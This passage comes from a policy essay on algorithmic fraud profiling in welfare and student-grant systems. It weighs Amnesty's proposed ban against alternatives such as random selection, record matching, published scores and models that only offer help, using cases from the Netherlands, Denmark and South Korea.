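Amnesty and the Dutch education ministry disagree about what DUO's results show. Checks prompted by the profile found misuse of the grant in 28 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 per cent in a random sample. That is at least seven times the random sample's rate, and a far bigger improvement than Rotterdam reported for its learned model. If the audit was right about age and type of education, most of the improvement must have come from distance to the parents' home or from something else in how staff chose and investigated cases.

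Amnesty replies that a system is hardly effective if more than 60 per cent of its checks fall on innocent students, and that the average doesn't show which students they are. Both are fair points. Amnesty also says that if fraud is very rare, almost any targeted selection is guaranteed to beat random selection. That is wrong, because choosing students by the last digit of their phone number would do no better than chance, however rare fraud was.

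Dutch public bodies are divided too. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for assessing whether a profile finds more violations than random checks would. In May 2026 a national commission on discrimination and racism called on the government to stop data-driven profiling and use fair alternatives such as random selection. The commission found little convincing evidence that profiling is more efficient.

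In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang and colleagues reach the narrower conclusion that developers should justify predictive systems before anyone treats them as legitimate. They mean systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Several of the problems they find also arise in welfare, such as labels that miss what matters, populations that change, and people who cannot contest the result. They also point out that an accurate prediction does not show which action would help. DUO's profile would fall outside their definition because people wrote it. Many fraud checks would too, because they concern past payments, but most of the same objections apply to them.

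### If the model goes, who chooses?

An agency without a model still has to decide whom to check. Its staff may also be biased, as Amsterdam's were, and if it relies on anonymous tips, those can reflect neighbours' personal dislikes.

In Denmark, people already select most of the cases for investigation. In 2017, according to Pulitzer Center, leads from the national data unit made up 26 per cent of the cases that local fraud officials chose to investigate, and anonymous tips made up 14 per cent. Nearly half came from the officials' own leads. The article infers that the data unit is more effective than tips, but these figures are shares of the caseload and don't show how often each source uncovered fraud. In Copenhagen, tips from schools and social workers prompt more investigations than the data unit does. If Denmark closed the unit and changed nothing else, local officials and informants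 would make almost all the selections, and the article gives no measure of their bias.

A ban would therefore protect people only if the agency also restricted tips and hunches. Amnesty partly addresses this by recommending that governments investigate fraud only if they have concrete evidence about the individual. A detailed tip might meet that standard, but a vague one like "she never seems to go to work" should not.

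#### Random selection

If the invented agency chose its 1,000 checks at random, it would find 60 fewer frauds than with its model. To find as many, it would need about 4,000 random checks, 3,920 of them on honest people.

In return, it would stop checking the same people repeatedly. An honest claimant would have a 10 per cent chance of a check each year. Over five years, about 41 per cent of honest claimants would have at least one check, and about one in 100,000 would have one every year.

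Whether this is a good exchange depends on the model and the check. Little would be lost by giving up Rotterdam's small improvement over chance, but an agency whose rule finds seven times as many errors would lose more, and might reasonably look for a less discriminatory version first. Equal chances of being checked also don't make the consequences equal, and a woman in a refuge would need a safe procedure even if she were selected by lottery.

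#### Matching facts

Amnesty accepts one kind of targeted check. If an employer reports different earnings from those on a person's form, the agency may correct the figure or ask for documents. This check is based on a discrepancy in the person's own record rather than their resemblance to other people. Amnesty adds that the agency should carry the burden of proof, be cautious about penalties, and test whether such checks fall mostly on marginalized groups.

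Those conditions matter because Robodebt, MiDAS and the Social Card all compared official records. Robodebt compared a fortnight's income with a year's average, so the discrepancies it flagged often came from seasonal work. MiDAS found real conflicts between records but treated them as proof of fraud. Serbia's Social Card used records that could be wrong or out of date.

A safer system would compare records for the same person, period and kind of income. The agency would ask about any difference before charging anything, and an official could accept an unexpected answer. Comparing the fruit picker's reports with her payslips for the same fortnights would show no discrepancy. Matching can still miss what no register records, such as cash wages or a partner who has secretly moved in, so an agency might add some random checks.

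#### Simple published scores

An agency could also publish a short points table. The Fragile Families result suggests that this may sometimes lose little accuracy, but in Catalonia a random forest ranked jobseekers much better than either the employment service's table or a logistic regression.

Publishing DUO's criteria would have let students challenge them years earlier. It would not have made the criteria fair, and publication can help people manipulate scores, as officials did in Colombia. Simple formulas can also be inaccurate. Most proxy means tests are simple formulas, and Frota cites research estimating that some miss more than 70 per cent of poor households. Amnesty's ban would still cover published scores for fraud checks.

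Another option is to prevent errors before anyone has to look for them. Amnesty recommends simpler procedures, help desks and instructions in plain language. Denmark's benefit authority has considered running its algorithms when people first apply, so that fewer have to repay large sums later. Amnesty would object to that too, but reminding every applicant of the most commonly misunderstood rule would require no profiling.

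### Models that only offer help

Suppose an agency used the woman's eight moves to offer her a call from a housing adviser. An accurate high score would then do her some good, and she could decline the call if the score was wrong. The most serious error would be a low score that left someone who needs help without an offer.

South Korea uses machine learning this way. After a mother and two daughters in Seoul took their own lives in 2014, leaving money for their rent, the government built a system to find households that were missing out on support. It looks for signs such as unpaid health insurance contributions and disconnected electricity, and sends local officials lists of households to contact. Frota cites the system in support of using algorithms to find people wrongly excluded.

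Its limits showed in 2022, when another mother and her two daughters died in Suwon although their unpaid insurance contributions had brought them to officials' attention. An official went to their registered address, but they had moved and had reportedly kept their new address off the register to avoid creditors. Nobody had planned for a household that was both in need and in hiding, and a better score would not have helped the official find it.

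Such systems also process a lot of private data about people who never asked for help. An agency that wants these people to accept its calls should keep the data away from fraud investigators. Amnesty's definition of risk profiling concerns rule-breaking, so a search for people to help would fall outside it. The same is probably true of a model used to offer training to jobseekers. Aid eligibility is less clear, because the proposed ban mentions systems that determine eligibility. In Togo, a machine-learning model used for this purpose reached more of the poorest people than the government's other realistic option.

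### A better model or more places?

When profiling is meant to help people, a government can improve its predictions or help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), by Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Perdomo, compares how many more of the people in greatest need a programme would reach with a small improvement in the model or a small increase in capacity. It applies this method to long-term unemployment in Germany.

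Take 10,000 jobseekers, of whom 1,000 need help most, and a programme with 1,000 places. If need and predicted need both follow bell curves, the numbers work out roughly like this:

| Share of the variation in need that the model explains | Places | People in greatest need reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 1,000 | 100 |
| None (random selection) | 1,500 | 150 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 180 |
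| 20% | 1,000 | 290 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 320 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 390 |

If a programme currently selects people at random, introducing even a weak model helps more than adding 500 places. Once the model explains 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, raising that by five percentage points reaches only about 30 more people, while adding 500 places reaches about 100 more. Fischer-Abaigar et al. find the same general pattern: better prediction helps most when the existing model explains almost nothing or is already close to perfect, and extra capacity often helps more in between.

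Amnesty cites earlier research by Perdomo and others for the broader claim that adding resources is more efficient than predicting, even if the predictions are accurate. The 2025 results do not support this in every case. The comparison also depends on prices, since 500 training places may cost far more than a better model. The comparison does not apply to fraud checks, where extra capacity means investigating more honest people.

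The table does not show that extra places also give jobseekers whose difficulties appear nowhere in the records a better chance of getting help. Their scores may stay low however much the model improves, but a programme with more places goes further down the list.
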